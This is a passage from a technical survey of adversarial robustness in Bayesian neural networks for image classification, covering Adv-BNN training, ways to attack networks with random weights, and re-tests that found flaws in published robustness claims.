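The prior is a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation σ₀, which was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on the other data sets. For each weight, the KL term then has an exact formula:

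$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 0.05 matches the CIFAR-10 prior, so its KL penalty is zero. If σ shrinks to 0.005, the penalty rises to 1.81, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. This penalty keeps the network random, because fitting the labels alone would usually favour less noise.

Liu and colleagues found that the penalty can be too strong for a small data set or a large network, so they multiply it by a factor α between 0 and 1. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and α = 1/50 elsewhere. Setting α to 1/50 has the same optimum as counting every training image fifty times, so STL-10's 5,000 training images count as 250,000. The prior then has much less influence relative to the data, and training can reduce the noise more freely.

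### One training iteration

Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images with ten steps of PGD, drawing new weights at every step.
2. Draw another set of weights, w = μ + exp(s)z, where z is standard Gaussian noise.
3. Run the adversarial examples through the network with these weights and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Add the KL term, multiplied by α/N.
5. Backpropagate the total to μ and s, and update both.

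The second step uses new weights, so the adversarial examples in the update must carry over to a network they were not generated against.

The fifth step uses the reparameterised gradient from Bayes by Backprop. If g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w, the gradient for μ is also g, and the gradient for s is g·exp(s)·z. For a weight with μ = 0.10 and σ = exp(s) = 0.02, a draw of z = 1.5 gives w = 0.13, and z = −1.5 gives w = 0.07. If g is 2 at both values, the gradients for s are 0.06 and −0.06, which cancel, so the loss has no effect on the noise level. But if the loss curves upwards, so that g is 3 at 0.13 and 1 at 0.07, the gradients are 0.09 and −0.03. Their average is positive, so the update lowers s.

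Training therefore reduces the noise on weights where the loss curves sharply, while the KL term keeps the noise on the other weights near the prior's level. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' trained networks, where the weights' standard deviations formed two groups, one with small values and one with large values. They suggest that the weights in the noisier group are either imprecisely estimated or unimportant to the prediction.

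### The argument from local Lipschitz values

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian weights and adversarial training both work by limiting the steepness of the loss around an image, which they call the local Lipschitz value. The two methods could therefore easily be redundant.

For adversarial training, the connection with steepness follows from a first-order approximation. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL, and the largest such increase within the budget comes from the FGSM step. It equals ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial training therefore comes close to minimising

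$$L(w,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\big\|_1$$

Adversarial training keeps the gradient small at the training images, but this effect carries over poorly to new ones. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) trained VGG16 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/256 and tracked the size of the gradient. It settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images as training went on. Robust accuracy showed a similar gap, as adversarial examples were hard to find near the training images but much easier to find near the test images.

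Adv-BNN is meant to close some of this gap. Liu and colleagues use the gap to motivate the combination and rely on experiments to support it, but they do not derive why randomness should carry over to test images better than adversarial training does. One plausible reason is that flattening the loss around each training image separately requires finely tuned weights, and noise in the weights limits how finely training can tune them.

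Their experiments measure accuracy, not the size of gradients on test images, so they do not test this explanation directly. If poor generalisation is the problem, random weights are also not the only way to reduce it. Liu and Hsieh trained a second network to generate images and added these to adversarial training. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.6% to 36.4% for a network with fixed weights.

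### The experiments

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with ordinary adversarial training, RSE, a BNN trained on clean images and an undefended network. They used three data sets, of which CIFAR-10 was the easiest. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, but they are larger, at 96 × 96 pixels. ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet, has 18,073 training images of 64 × 64 pixels and many more classes. The networks were VGG models, except for a smaller one on STL-10.

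The perturbation budget for training was 8/256 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 on ImageNet-143. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps. For networks with random components, it drew one new set of weights or noise at each step, which is called single-sample PGD. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with clean accuracy in the first row.

| Budget ε | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | STL-10, adversarial training | STL-10, Adv-BNN |
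|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| 0.015 | 58.3 | 68.7 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.055 | 15.5 | 26.9 | 12.8 | 27.2 |
| 0.07 | 10.3 | 18.6 | 7.0 | 21.1 |

At ε = 0.035, slightly above the training budget, Adv-BNN's accuracy under attack was higher than that of adversarial training by 14.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on STL-10. Its clean accuracy was lower by 0.6 and 3.3 points, which Liu and colleagues say a smaller α could recover. On ImageNet-143, clean accuracy was 48.7% for adversarial training and 47.3% for Adv-BNN. Under attack at the training budget of 0.01, adversarial training reached 23.0% and Adv-BNN 39.3%. At twice that budget, they reached 7.5% and 24.6%.

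These gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images, since the sampling error is around half a percentage point with 7,000 to 10,000 images in each test set. Adv-BNN also needed little extra training time. Its absolute robustness was less remarkable, because its 45.4% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reached with a wide deterministic network at the slightly smaller budget of 8/255. The case for Adv-BNN therefore depends on its advantage over a baseline with the same architecture.

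Liu and colleagues reasoned in advance that a significant improvement would mean that randomness and adversarial training contribute independently. The models they compared support part of this inference, because they include each ingredient alone and both together. None combines adversarial training with RSE's hand-set noise, so the comparison can't show whether the learned distribution over weights matters or whether any noise would have the same effect. The KL term also complicates the inference because it penalises large weights, and ordinary regularisation might have helped the baseline in the same way.

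### How far the authors' checks reach

The attack is the crucial part of the evaluation. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker should maximise the loss averaged over weight draws. They say that PGD with one weight draw per step does this approximately, because the noise from successive steps cancels by the law of large numbers. They cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which advises attackers of randomised classifiers to estimate the average gradient from samples at each step. That advice doesn't specify how many samples to use, and Liu and colleagues used one.

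They did check whether 20 steps were enough. Another defence, adversarial logit pairing, had looked strong until other researchers gave the attack more steps. For Adv-BNN, accuracy levelled off soon after 20 steps and stayed there up to 1,000. This is good evidence that the attack was not stopping too early, but it doesn't show whether the attack was moving in the right direction. PGD as they define it uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that for some pixel, three out of four weight draws give a gradient of 0.1 and the fourth gives −0.9. The average is −0.15, so the attacker should lower the pixel. Single-sample PGD instead raises it three times out of four, and more steps make it more likely to finish at the wrong end of the permitted range.

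Even without the problem of signs, the effect of the noise shrinks slowly as the attack takes more steps. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) quotes a standard result that, with a suitable step size, the error of a noisy gradient method after T steps shrinks like 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 would then reduce the noise term by a factor of about seven. Zimmermann later saw a similar plateau on STL-10, where going beyond 150 steps did not help the attack, but averaging the gradient over several draws at each step lowered accuracy further.

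Another check varied the number of forward passes behind each prediction. On ImageNet-143, 10 to 20 passes were enough, both on clean images and at attack budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. This shows how much computation the network needs for prediction, but it is little evidence about the strength of the attack. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) separately varied the number of weight draws used for prediction and for the attack. When the attack used 100 draws against a BNN trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy was 35.8% when the network predicted from a single draw and 36.5% when it averaged 100. In the paper's other experiments, accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws. One would therefore expect accuracy to stay flat as the number of prediction draws changes, whether the attack is strong or weak.

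The transfer experiments looked at the networks from another side. Liu and colleagues generated adversarial examples on each of the five models and tried them on the others. For source model A and target model B, they computed

$$\rho_{A\to B} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}[B] - \mathrm{Acc}[B \mid A]}{\mathrm{Acc}[B] - \mathrm{Acc}[B \mid B]}$$

where Acc[B] is B's clean accuracy and Acc[B | A] is its accuracy on examples made with A. If B falls from 80% to 40% under an attack on itself and to 60% under examples from A, then ρ is 0.5. Adversarial training, RSE and Adv-BNN scored about 0.5 to 0.6 against one another, which Liu and colleagues interpret as some robustness to black-box attack in all three.

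This test could have exposed a badly broken attack, because a ρ above 1 would mean that examples made against another network did more damage than the direct attack, a well-known symptom of gradient masking. None of the reported values is above 1, but the direct attack could still have a milder weakness, because the transferred examples may also have worked poorly against Adv-BNN. If the direct attack is too weak, ρ also overstates how well examples transfer, because that attack's success is in the denominator.

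### The Bayesian network without adversarial training

The paper's clearest result is that the BNN trained on clean images was no more robust than the undefended network. Liu and colleagues conclude that a BNN has "no defense functionality" by itself. Single-sample PGD is a weak attack, but that doesn't undermine this finding, because any successful attack proves a network vulnerable. The BNN and the undefended network also had largely the same weaknesses, since ρ in the transfer tests between them was about 0.85 in both directions.

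In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) took up this finding and interpreted adversarial training as an indirect way to increase a BNN's randomness. They proposed increasing it directly, with a penalty that makes the output's sensitivity more even across the inputs and varies the direction of that sensitivity between weight draws.

It is unclear why weight noise seemed to add 14 points to adversarial training when it did nothing for a BNN on its own. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. Däubener and Fischer's analysis suggests a less favourable explanation. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that a sampled attack misses the best direction by more when the average gradient is small compared with its variation between draws. Adversarial training shrinks the average gradient, so the same weight noise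 could hide much more of the gradient in Adv-BNN than in a plain BNN, which would make a single-sample attack weaker against the combined method. Telling the two explanations apart requires an attack with less noise in its gradients.

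## How to attack a network with random weights, and the re-test of Adv-BNN

PGD needs a gradient at every step, but a BNN has a different gradient for each draw of its weights, so an attacker has to decide how many draws to take and how to combine their gradients. Liu and colleagues took one draw per step when they tested Adv-BNN. In July 2019, Zimmermann repeated part of that test with gradients averaged over several draws, and most of Adv-BNN's advantage over ordinary adversarial training disappeared.

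### Three forms of PGD

Single-sample PGD draws one set of weights w_t from the distribution q at each step and uses its gradient:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w_t, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad w_t \sim q$$

Averaged-gradient PGD, which Zimmermann proposed for Adv-BNN, takes M draws at the same point and averages their gradients before it moves:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(w_i, x^{t}, y)\Big)\Big)$$

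Mean-prediction PGD averages the probabilities that the M draws give to the true label, and then follows the gradient of a single loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\Big[-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x^{t}, w_i)\Big]\Big)\Big)$$

With M = 1, all three are the same attack. For larger M, averaged-gradient and mean-prediction PGD both need M forward and backward passes per step, so averaging gradients instead of probabilities saves no computation. Feng and colleagues used mean-prediction PGD with ten draws per step in their tests of BNNs and found they did not need more.

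All three forms can fail for a purely numerical reason. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) found that their networks were often so confident that the probability of the correct class was effectively 1, which left no usable gradient. They switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. For this reason, Feng and colleagues advise attackers to monitor the gradients throughout an attack.

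### Why more steps may not help

Liu and colleagues relied on the law of large numbers, which applies to the steps of single-sample PGD. But each step uses only the sign of a gradient, so in the long run the average step is α times the average sign, E[sign(g)]. The attacker wants the sign of the average gradient, sign(E[g]), which can point in the opposite direction.

Suppose the gradient for some pixel is +1 in 90% of weight draws and −19 in the other 10%. Its mean is 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, so the attacker should lower the pixel. But single-sample PGD raises it in nine steps out of ten. If the budget is 8 brightness levels and the step size is 2, a pixel that starts at its original value can take nine positions, from −8 to +8. After many steps, it is at +8, the wrong end, about 89% of the time, and within one step of +8 about 99% of the time.

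More steps don't change those percentages, so an attack with this fault would reach a plateau like the one Liu and colleagues saw.

Averaging the gradients before taking the sign helps, but this example requires many draws. With five draws per step, the sign is right only 41% of the time, because the average is negative only if the five include at least one of the rare large gradients. The sign is right 65% of the time with ten draws and 94% of the time with 100.

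The noise in this example is deliberately skewed. If the noise is symmetric around the mean, most sampled gradients have the right sign and single-sample PGD drifts in the right direction, but it may leave much of the budget unused. If the gradient follows a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 10, for instance, it is negative in 54% of draws. With the same budget and step size, the pixel then moves back and forth over the whole range and ends up, on average, only about 2 of the permitted 8 levels below its starting value.

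Smaller steps would fix this if there were enough of them. With a step size of 0.1, the average change is about 7.4 levels. In the lopsided example, smaller steps would only make the pixel settle closer to the wrong end.

An attacker could also drop the sign and step along the raw gradient. The average step in the lopsided example would then be −α, in the right direction. Liu and colleagues derive their attack in this form in an appendix, where the law of large numbers supports it. But the main text of the Adv-BNN paper defines PGD with the sign, and Zimmermann's comment writes both attacks without it, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which version produced the published figures.

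Taking the sign of the gradient is useful once the gradient is reliable, because every pixel then moves by the full step size even where the loss is nearly flat. In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) put the sign back into Zimmermann's averaged step and found that this made the attack stronger.

### Why the average loss is the wrong target

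Averaging gradients removes noise, but the attack still targets the average loss instead of the mean prediction. A perturbation can greatly raise the average loss without changing the class the BNN predicts.

In an example with two classes, two draws of the weights give the true class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. Their mean is 0.65, so the BNN classifies the input correctly. The table compares two perturbations that the attacker might be able to make.

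| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average loss | Mean prediction | Loss of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Perturbation A | 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 0.505 | 0.68 |
| Perturbation B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.475 | 0.74 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses A, even though the BNN still answers correctly under A. Only B lowers the mean predicted probability of the correct class below 0.5. The loss of the mean prediction is therefore higher for B, so an attacker who maximises that loss chooses B. With two classes, this loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69, exactly when the BNN is wrong.

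The average loss is a poor objective for the attack because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so one badly fooled network can dominate it. That network has much less influence on the mean prediction. Once p for draw 2 is down to 0.06, reducing it to zero would lower the mean by only another 0.03.

The choice of target affects the attack's direction more as the attack proceeds. Let p_i be the probability that draw i gives to the true class, and z_i the corresponding log-odds. The average loss weights the gradient of z_i by 1 − p_i, while the mean prediction weights it by p_i(1 − p_i). Before the attack, both put most of the weight on draw 2. When p_2 has fallen to 0.06, draw 2 is already fooled, but the average loss still gives it about 19 times the weight of draw 1. The mean prediction gives the two draws almost equal weight, so the attack starts to target draw 1. The choice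 of target may therefore matter little when the budget is small or the draws nearly agree, and more when some draws are much easier to fool than others.

The average loss is an upper limit on the loss of the mean prediction because −log is a convex function. Raising the average loss therefore does not necessarily raise the loss of the mean prediction, which is the general reason Feng and colleagues consider averaged gradients the weaker attack. Däubener and Fischer note that the two targets have the same gradient when the loss is linear, such as the gap between the true class and one fixed rival class. An attacker can therefore average gradients without this problem by switching to a linear loss.

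The appendix to the Adv-BNN paper justifies attacking the average loss by assuming that the network picks the label with the lowest average loss. The attack would suit a network that predicted this way. But elsewhere the paper says the network predicts by averaging the class probabilities, which is the rule the table uses.

### Expectation over transformation

The practice of averaging over randomness during an attack predates Adv-BNN. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends it under the name expectation over transformation (EOT), and credits a 2017 paper by Athalye and others, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The original setting was a classifier f that first applies a random transformation t to its input, for instance a random crop. The attacker optimises the expected output, using the identity

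$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

and estimates the right-hand side from several samples at each step. For a BNN, one replaces the random transformation with a random draw of the weights.

The identity doesn't specify whether f is the classifier's output or its loss, and later authors have used the name EOT for both attacks. Feng and colleagues take EOT to mean attacking the loss of the expected prediction. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) uses it for PGD on an average of 80 gradients. A claim that a BNN withstood EOT is therefore hard to assess without the formula for the attack.

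No amount of averaging tells the attacker which weights the network will use for its next prediction. Däubener and Fischer work out the consequences for networks whose class scores are linear in the input. A perturbation δ then fails exactly when

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\|\nabla\|\,\cos\theta} > \|\delta\|$$

or when cos θ is zero or negative. The margin is the gap between the scores of the true class and a rival, ∇ is the gradient of that gap, and both belong to the draws used for prediction. The angle θ separates the attack from the direction that closes the gap fastest. With a margin of 0.4 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aligned attack needs a length of 0.2. An attack that is 60 degrees off needs 0.4.

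Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker cannot fully remove the defender's advantage, even with infinitely many draws, because the prediction uses different draws. The advantage is probably small in practice, since their networks were about as robust with one prediction draw as with 100, even though 100 draws leave the defender little randomness to exploit. They note that an iterated attack uses new draws at every step, so a few per step may be enough.

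An attack can also fail by stopping too close to the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack is prone to this because it tries to keep the change to the image small. Its confidence setting κ controls how far past the boundary the image must go. Against Adv-BNN, Jeddi and colleagues measured 78.9% accuracy at κ = 0, 49.1% at κ = 2 and 16.0% at κ = 5. A deterministic network with adversarial training scored 0% at every setting, as expected when an attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation.

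The attack probably left the image just across the decision boundary, and newly sampled weights then shifted the boundary so that the image was classified correctly again. Adv-BNN's high score at κ = 0 is therefore not evidence of robustness. PGD has less of this problem because it keeps raising the loss after the image is first misclassified.

### Attacking the mean weights

Däubener and colleagues proposed a much cheaper attack, which avoids sampling altogether. It sets every weight to its posterior mean, treats the result as an ordinary network and attacks that. The FGSM version is

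$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\mathbb{E}_q[w], x, y)\big)$$

The network with mean weights computes a different function from the mean prediction. A ReLU unit whose only weight has mean zero always outputs zero in the mean-weights network, but its average output over the posterior is positive. The attack works if the two functions are similar enough for adversarial examples to transfer. That is plausible for the single Gaussian peak of variational inference, but less so for HMC draws from several separate peaks, because averaging their weights might not give a good network.

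The attack was tested on BNNs trained by variational inference on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 50 weight draws per prediction and 20 repeats of each experiment. One FGSM step on the mean weights was about as effective as FGSM averaged over five weight draws on MNIST, or seven on FashionMNIST. On MNIST, the step on the mean weights took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 milliseconds for FGSM averaged over five draws.

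The mean-weights attack, which takes a single step along a noise-free gradient, was also stronger than ten noisy steps of single-sample PGD, even though its gradient came from a slightly different network. PGD with two draws per step matched the mean-weights attack on FashionMNIST and beat it on MNIST, and PGD with more draws beat it on both.

Repeating the mean-weights attack for many steps made it less effective, because the perturbation became too specific to that one network. A perturbation can also become too specific to a few sets of weights if the attacker draws them once and keeps them fixed, as in Bekasov and Murray's experiment on spheres. Still, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking such fixed networks as a check whenever a BNN seems to resist all other attacks.

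The speed of the mean-weights attack is most useful in adversarial training, which needs new attacks throughout. Däubener and colleagues replaced about 30% of training batches with adversarial examples. With the mean-weights attack, training took 134 seconds on MNIST and 336 on FashionMNIST. With PGD averaged over ten draws of the weights, it took 1,067 and 3,549 seconds. Only networks trained with five or ten draws per PGD step were consistently more robust than the one trained with the mean-weights attack.

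### Zimmermann's re-test

Zimmermann tested the Adv-BNN networks that Liu and colleagues had released, but only on STL-10, because problems in the published code ruled out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. Each attack ran for 150 steps, and each prediction averaged 40 draws.

Zimmermann reproduced the published accuracies exactly with single-sample PGD. Zimmermann then switched to averaged gradients, retuned the adversarial training of the deterministic baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN on adversarial examples from the averaged attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent and also includes the original baseline from Liu and colleagues, which they had attacked with 20 steps.

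| Network | Clean | ε = 0.035, single-sample | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, single-sample | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2 | 27.4 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

A deterministic network has only one gradient, so its accuracy is the same under both attacks. The second 31.2 in the last row may be a misprint, because doubling the budget lowered the accuracy of every other network much more. The comparison under the averaged attack doesn't depend on that number.

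Zimmermann concludes that there is "no strong evidence" that Adv-BNN is more robust than an adversarially trained deterministic network, and suggests that the retrained Adv-BNN's small lead may come from the choice of hyperparameters. Feng and colleagues go further and describe Zimmermann's comment as refuting the claims for Adv-BNN.

### What the comment establishes

The firmest result is that averaging the gradients lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by 7.3 points at ε = 0.035 and by 12.5 points at ε = 0.07, on the same network and data set. Both falls are far larger than the sampling error of about half a point. Any successful attack counts against a network's robustness, so these falls show that the original test overestimated Adv-BNN's, whether or not the rest of Zimmermann's analysis is right.

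The comparison with adversarial training is less clear, because Zimmermann changed both the attack and the baseline. Keeping the original baseline separates the two effects. Adv-BNN originally led that baseline by 10.2 points at ε = 0.035 and by 14.1 at ε = 0.07. The averaged attack alone cuts these leads by about 70% and 90%, to 2.9 and 1.6 points. Retuning the baseline as well puts Adv-BNN behind by 0.3 and 2.2 points.

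However, the retuned baseline's gains of 3.2 and 3.8 points under attack came with a 9.3-point loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Adv-BNN is almost as robust at ε = 0.035 and six points more accurate on unaltered images, so one could reasonably prefer it.

Linear interpolation between the two baselines suggests that a deterministic network with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9% might achieve about 28.5% at ε = 0.035 and 8.4% at ε = 0.07, which would leave Adv-BNN ahead by 1.8 and 0.2 points. This estimate is rough because two networks are weak evidence of the best trade-off available to deterministic ones.

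The retrained Adv-BNN is a better match for the retuned baseline, with a clean accuracy of 53.2% compared with 53.9%. It leads by 0.6 points at ε = 0.035 and by 2.6 at ε = 0.07. Sampling error from the choice of test images could easily explain the smaller lead, but probably not the larger one, which is about five times the sampling error of the difference. However, that calculation treats the two networks as fixed. Training either method again from another random start would give somewhat different results, and Zimmermann reports no repeated runs to measure that variation.

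The remaining attack error also favours the BNN. PGD on the deterministic baseline follows the exact gradient of the loss on the network's prediction. PGD on Adv-BNN follows an estimate from a number of weight draws that the comment doesn't specify, and it targets the average loss instead of the loss of the mean prediction. A better attack would probably lower the BNN's accuracy by more than the baseline's, which could erase a lead of 0.6 or even 2.6 points. Zimmermann also did not try the mean-weights attack, although Adv-BNN's Gaussian weights are well suited to it.

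The comment therefore gives good reason to reject a gain of 10 to 14 points on STL-10, but doesn't rule out a gain of a point or two. It also leaves the 14-point gain on CIFAR-10 untested. The attack had the same weakness there, but the correction could differ in size between data sets and networks. Liu and colleagues appear not to have published a reply.

### Later tests of Adv-BNN

Jeddi and colleagues tested Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 while evaluating Learn2Perturb, their own defence, which combines adversarial training with learned noise added to a network's internal features. Against a seven-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, an 18-layer residual network had 53.6% accuracy with Adv-BNN and 43.9% with ordinary adversarial training. On clean images, Adv-BNN had 82.2% accuracy and ordinary adversarial training had 85.5%. When they averaged 80 gradients per attack step, Adv-BNN still had 51.2% accuracy,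 compared with 53.3% for Learn2Perturb.

This appears to contradict Zimmermann's result. If the 80-gradient test used the same network, averaging took only 2.4 points off Adv-BNN's accuracy and left it 7.3 points ahead of the deterministic network. But Jeddi and colleagues do not say which network that test used, and seven steps is a short attack. They were also testing Adv-BNN as a rival to their own method, so they had no motive to exaggerate its robustness but little reason to look for the best attack on it.

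Their other figures for Adv-BNN also call for caution. The table comparing network sizes gives the same PGD accuracy, 54.62% with a spread of 0.06, for three different networks and for both Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb, which looks like a copying error. In one of those rows, Adv-BNN is more accurate under PGD (54.6%) than under FGSM (50.3%), although PGD should be the stronger attack. Making one small network 1.5 times as wide lowered Adv-BNN's PGD accuracy from 45.0% to 28.1%, while doubling its width raised it to 53.5%. Jeddi and colleagues take these erratic results as a sign that Bayesian methods need careful design for each architecture, but the results could also mean that some training runs failed.

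Jeddi and colleagues also state that Adv-BNN and the other defences they tested do not suffer from obfuscated gradients, and that Learn2Perturb passes the five checks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. They consider this a common problem in defences that inject random noise.

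Adv-BNN would not clearly pass the checks in any case. In the results of Jeddi and colleagues, a single-step attack beats an iterated one, and an unlimited attack fails on some images. Both are warning signs, though the first may be due to the copying error.

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the 53.6% figure from Jeddi and colleagues in a comparison of defences with random components, so this is not a second confirmation.

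Even when a gradient attack averages over many draws of the weights, it may not find the worst-case perturbation. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) examined several random defences, including Learn2Perturb, that their designers had already tested with EOT. It found that the defences' loss surfaces were still rough enough to obstruct gradient attacks. Averaging over the weights gives an accurate slope at one point, but on a rough surface the slope may be very different a short distance away. If Adv-BNN's loss surface is similar, 51.2% also overstates its robustness.

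## Whether Bayesian networks resist attack without adversarial training

The best-known experimental evidence that a BNN can resist attack without adversarial training came from Carbone and colleagues, who trained BNNs on unaltered MNIST and FashionMNIST images. Under PGD attack, their HMC network still classified 97.0% of the MNIST digits correctly, and their variational network 93.8%. Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found faults in the attack. They then trained their own BNNs and attacked them with PGD, and almost all had accuracies below 7%.

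### Warning signs in the original results

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images per data set with a budget of ε = 0.1, using 250 weight draws for each gradient and 15 steps of PGD. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
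| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random noise did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that the average gradient vanishes, as their theory predicts. But it also means PGD overstated the robustness of these networks. The HMC network's 97.0% accuracy against PGD on MNIST cannot be its accuracy against the best attack, because random noise alone reduced it to 85.0%.

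PGD was also weaker than single-step FGSM in three rows, and the 97.0% is slightly above the network's clean accuracy of about 95%, as though the attack had barely changed the images. These are typical signs of gradient masking, in which a model seems robust because its gradients are useless to the attack. A gradient of exactly zero would produce this pattern, because the sign of zero is zero and FGSM would leave the pixel unchanged, while random noise changes every pixel by the full budget.

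### Three faults in the attack

Feng and colleagues found that the code used averaged gradients instead of attacking the mean prediction. That alone would hardly explain accuracies above 90%.

A more damaging fault was numerical. The last layer of a classifier produces a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

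These BNNs tended to produce very large scores. If the true class leads every rival by 200, each rival has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Feng and colleagues call this overflow and report that it made the gradients zero for a large fraction of samples. They divided the scores by 100 while generating the attack, which reduces a lead of 200 to 2. If there is only one rival, it then has a probability of 12%, and the gradient is no longer zero. They tested the resulting images on the original network, without the rescaling.

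The code also applied the softmax twice. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax. Standard attack software expects raw scores, which is what deterministic networks usually supply, and applies a softmax of its own. With ten classes, a prediction that gives the true class a probability of 1 then becomes

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+9e^{0}} = \frac{2.718}{11.718} \approx 0.23$$

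A prediction that is certain and wrong gives the true class a probability of 1/11.718, or about 0.085. The loss the attacker tries to raise therefore ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas the correct loss starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the code of every paper they re-examined.

How much harm the second softmax does by itself is less clear. If p is the probability of the true class, the compressed loss equals −p plus a term that always lies between 2.40 and 2.46. Its gradient is therefore shorter than that of the correct loss, −log p, but points in nearly the same direction. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's components, so for most pixels they should take the same step with either loss. This suggests that overflow caused most of the damage, but Feng and colleagues corrected all the faults together and do not report their separate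 effects.

In an appendix to one version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, PGD on MNIST left a deterministic network with 1.45% accuracy and an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks with 0.3%, but it left a variational BNN with 89.8%. They conclude that averaging networks trained from different starting points is not enough to make a model robust. This contrast would also arise if the attack worked on scores of ordinary size and failed on the BNN's large ones.

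### The corrected figures

With the faults removed, PGD broke both of the MNIST networks:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The comparison is itself flawed because the attack settings differed. Carbone and colleagues reported their figures for ε = 0.1 and 15 steps, while the re-test by Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and, according to their appendix, ε = 0.3. The released FGSM code defaults to 0.3 when the user sets no budget, which may explain the mismatch. The corrected figures prove that these networks are vulnerable at 0.3, where ordinary networks also fail, but they don't establish the correct figure at 0.1.

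Other tests largely fill this gap for variational inference. Blaas and Roberts attacked small variational BNNs on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and the most robust kept 30.9% accuracy. Carbone and colleagues used larger networks and training sets, but their 93.8% is still very hard to believe. The evidence on HMC at ε = 0.1 is more mixed.

Feng and colleagues also found averaged gradients and the double softmax in the code of a 2021 paper by Wicker and others on certified training. In that paper, an HMC network had 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST under attack at ε = 0.1. Feng and colleagues expect that a corrected attack with the same budget would reduce this to around 6%.

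### Making the network smoother

Some researchers have tried to make BNNs more robust by limiting how steeply their output can change. Blaas and Roberts prove that if g is the mean prediction of a fully connected BNN with D layers, then

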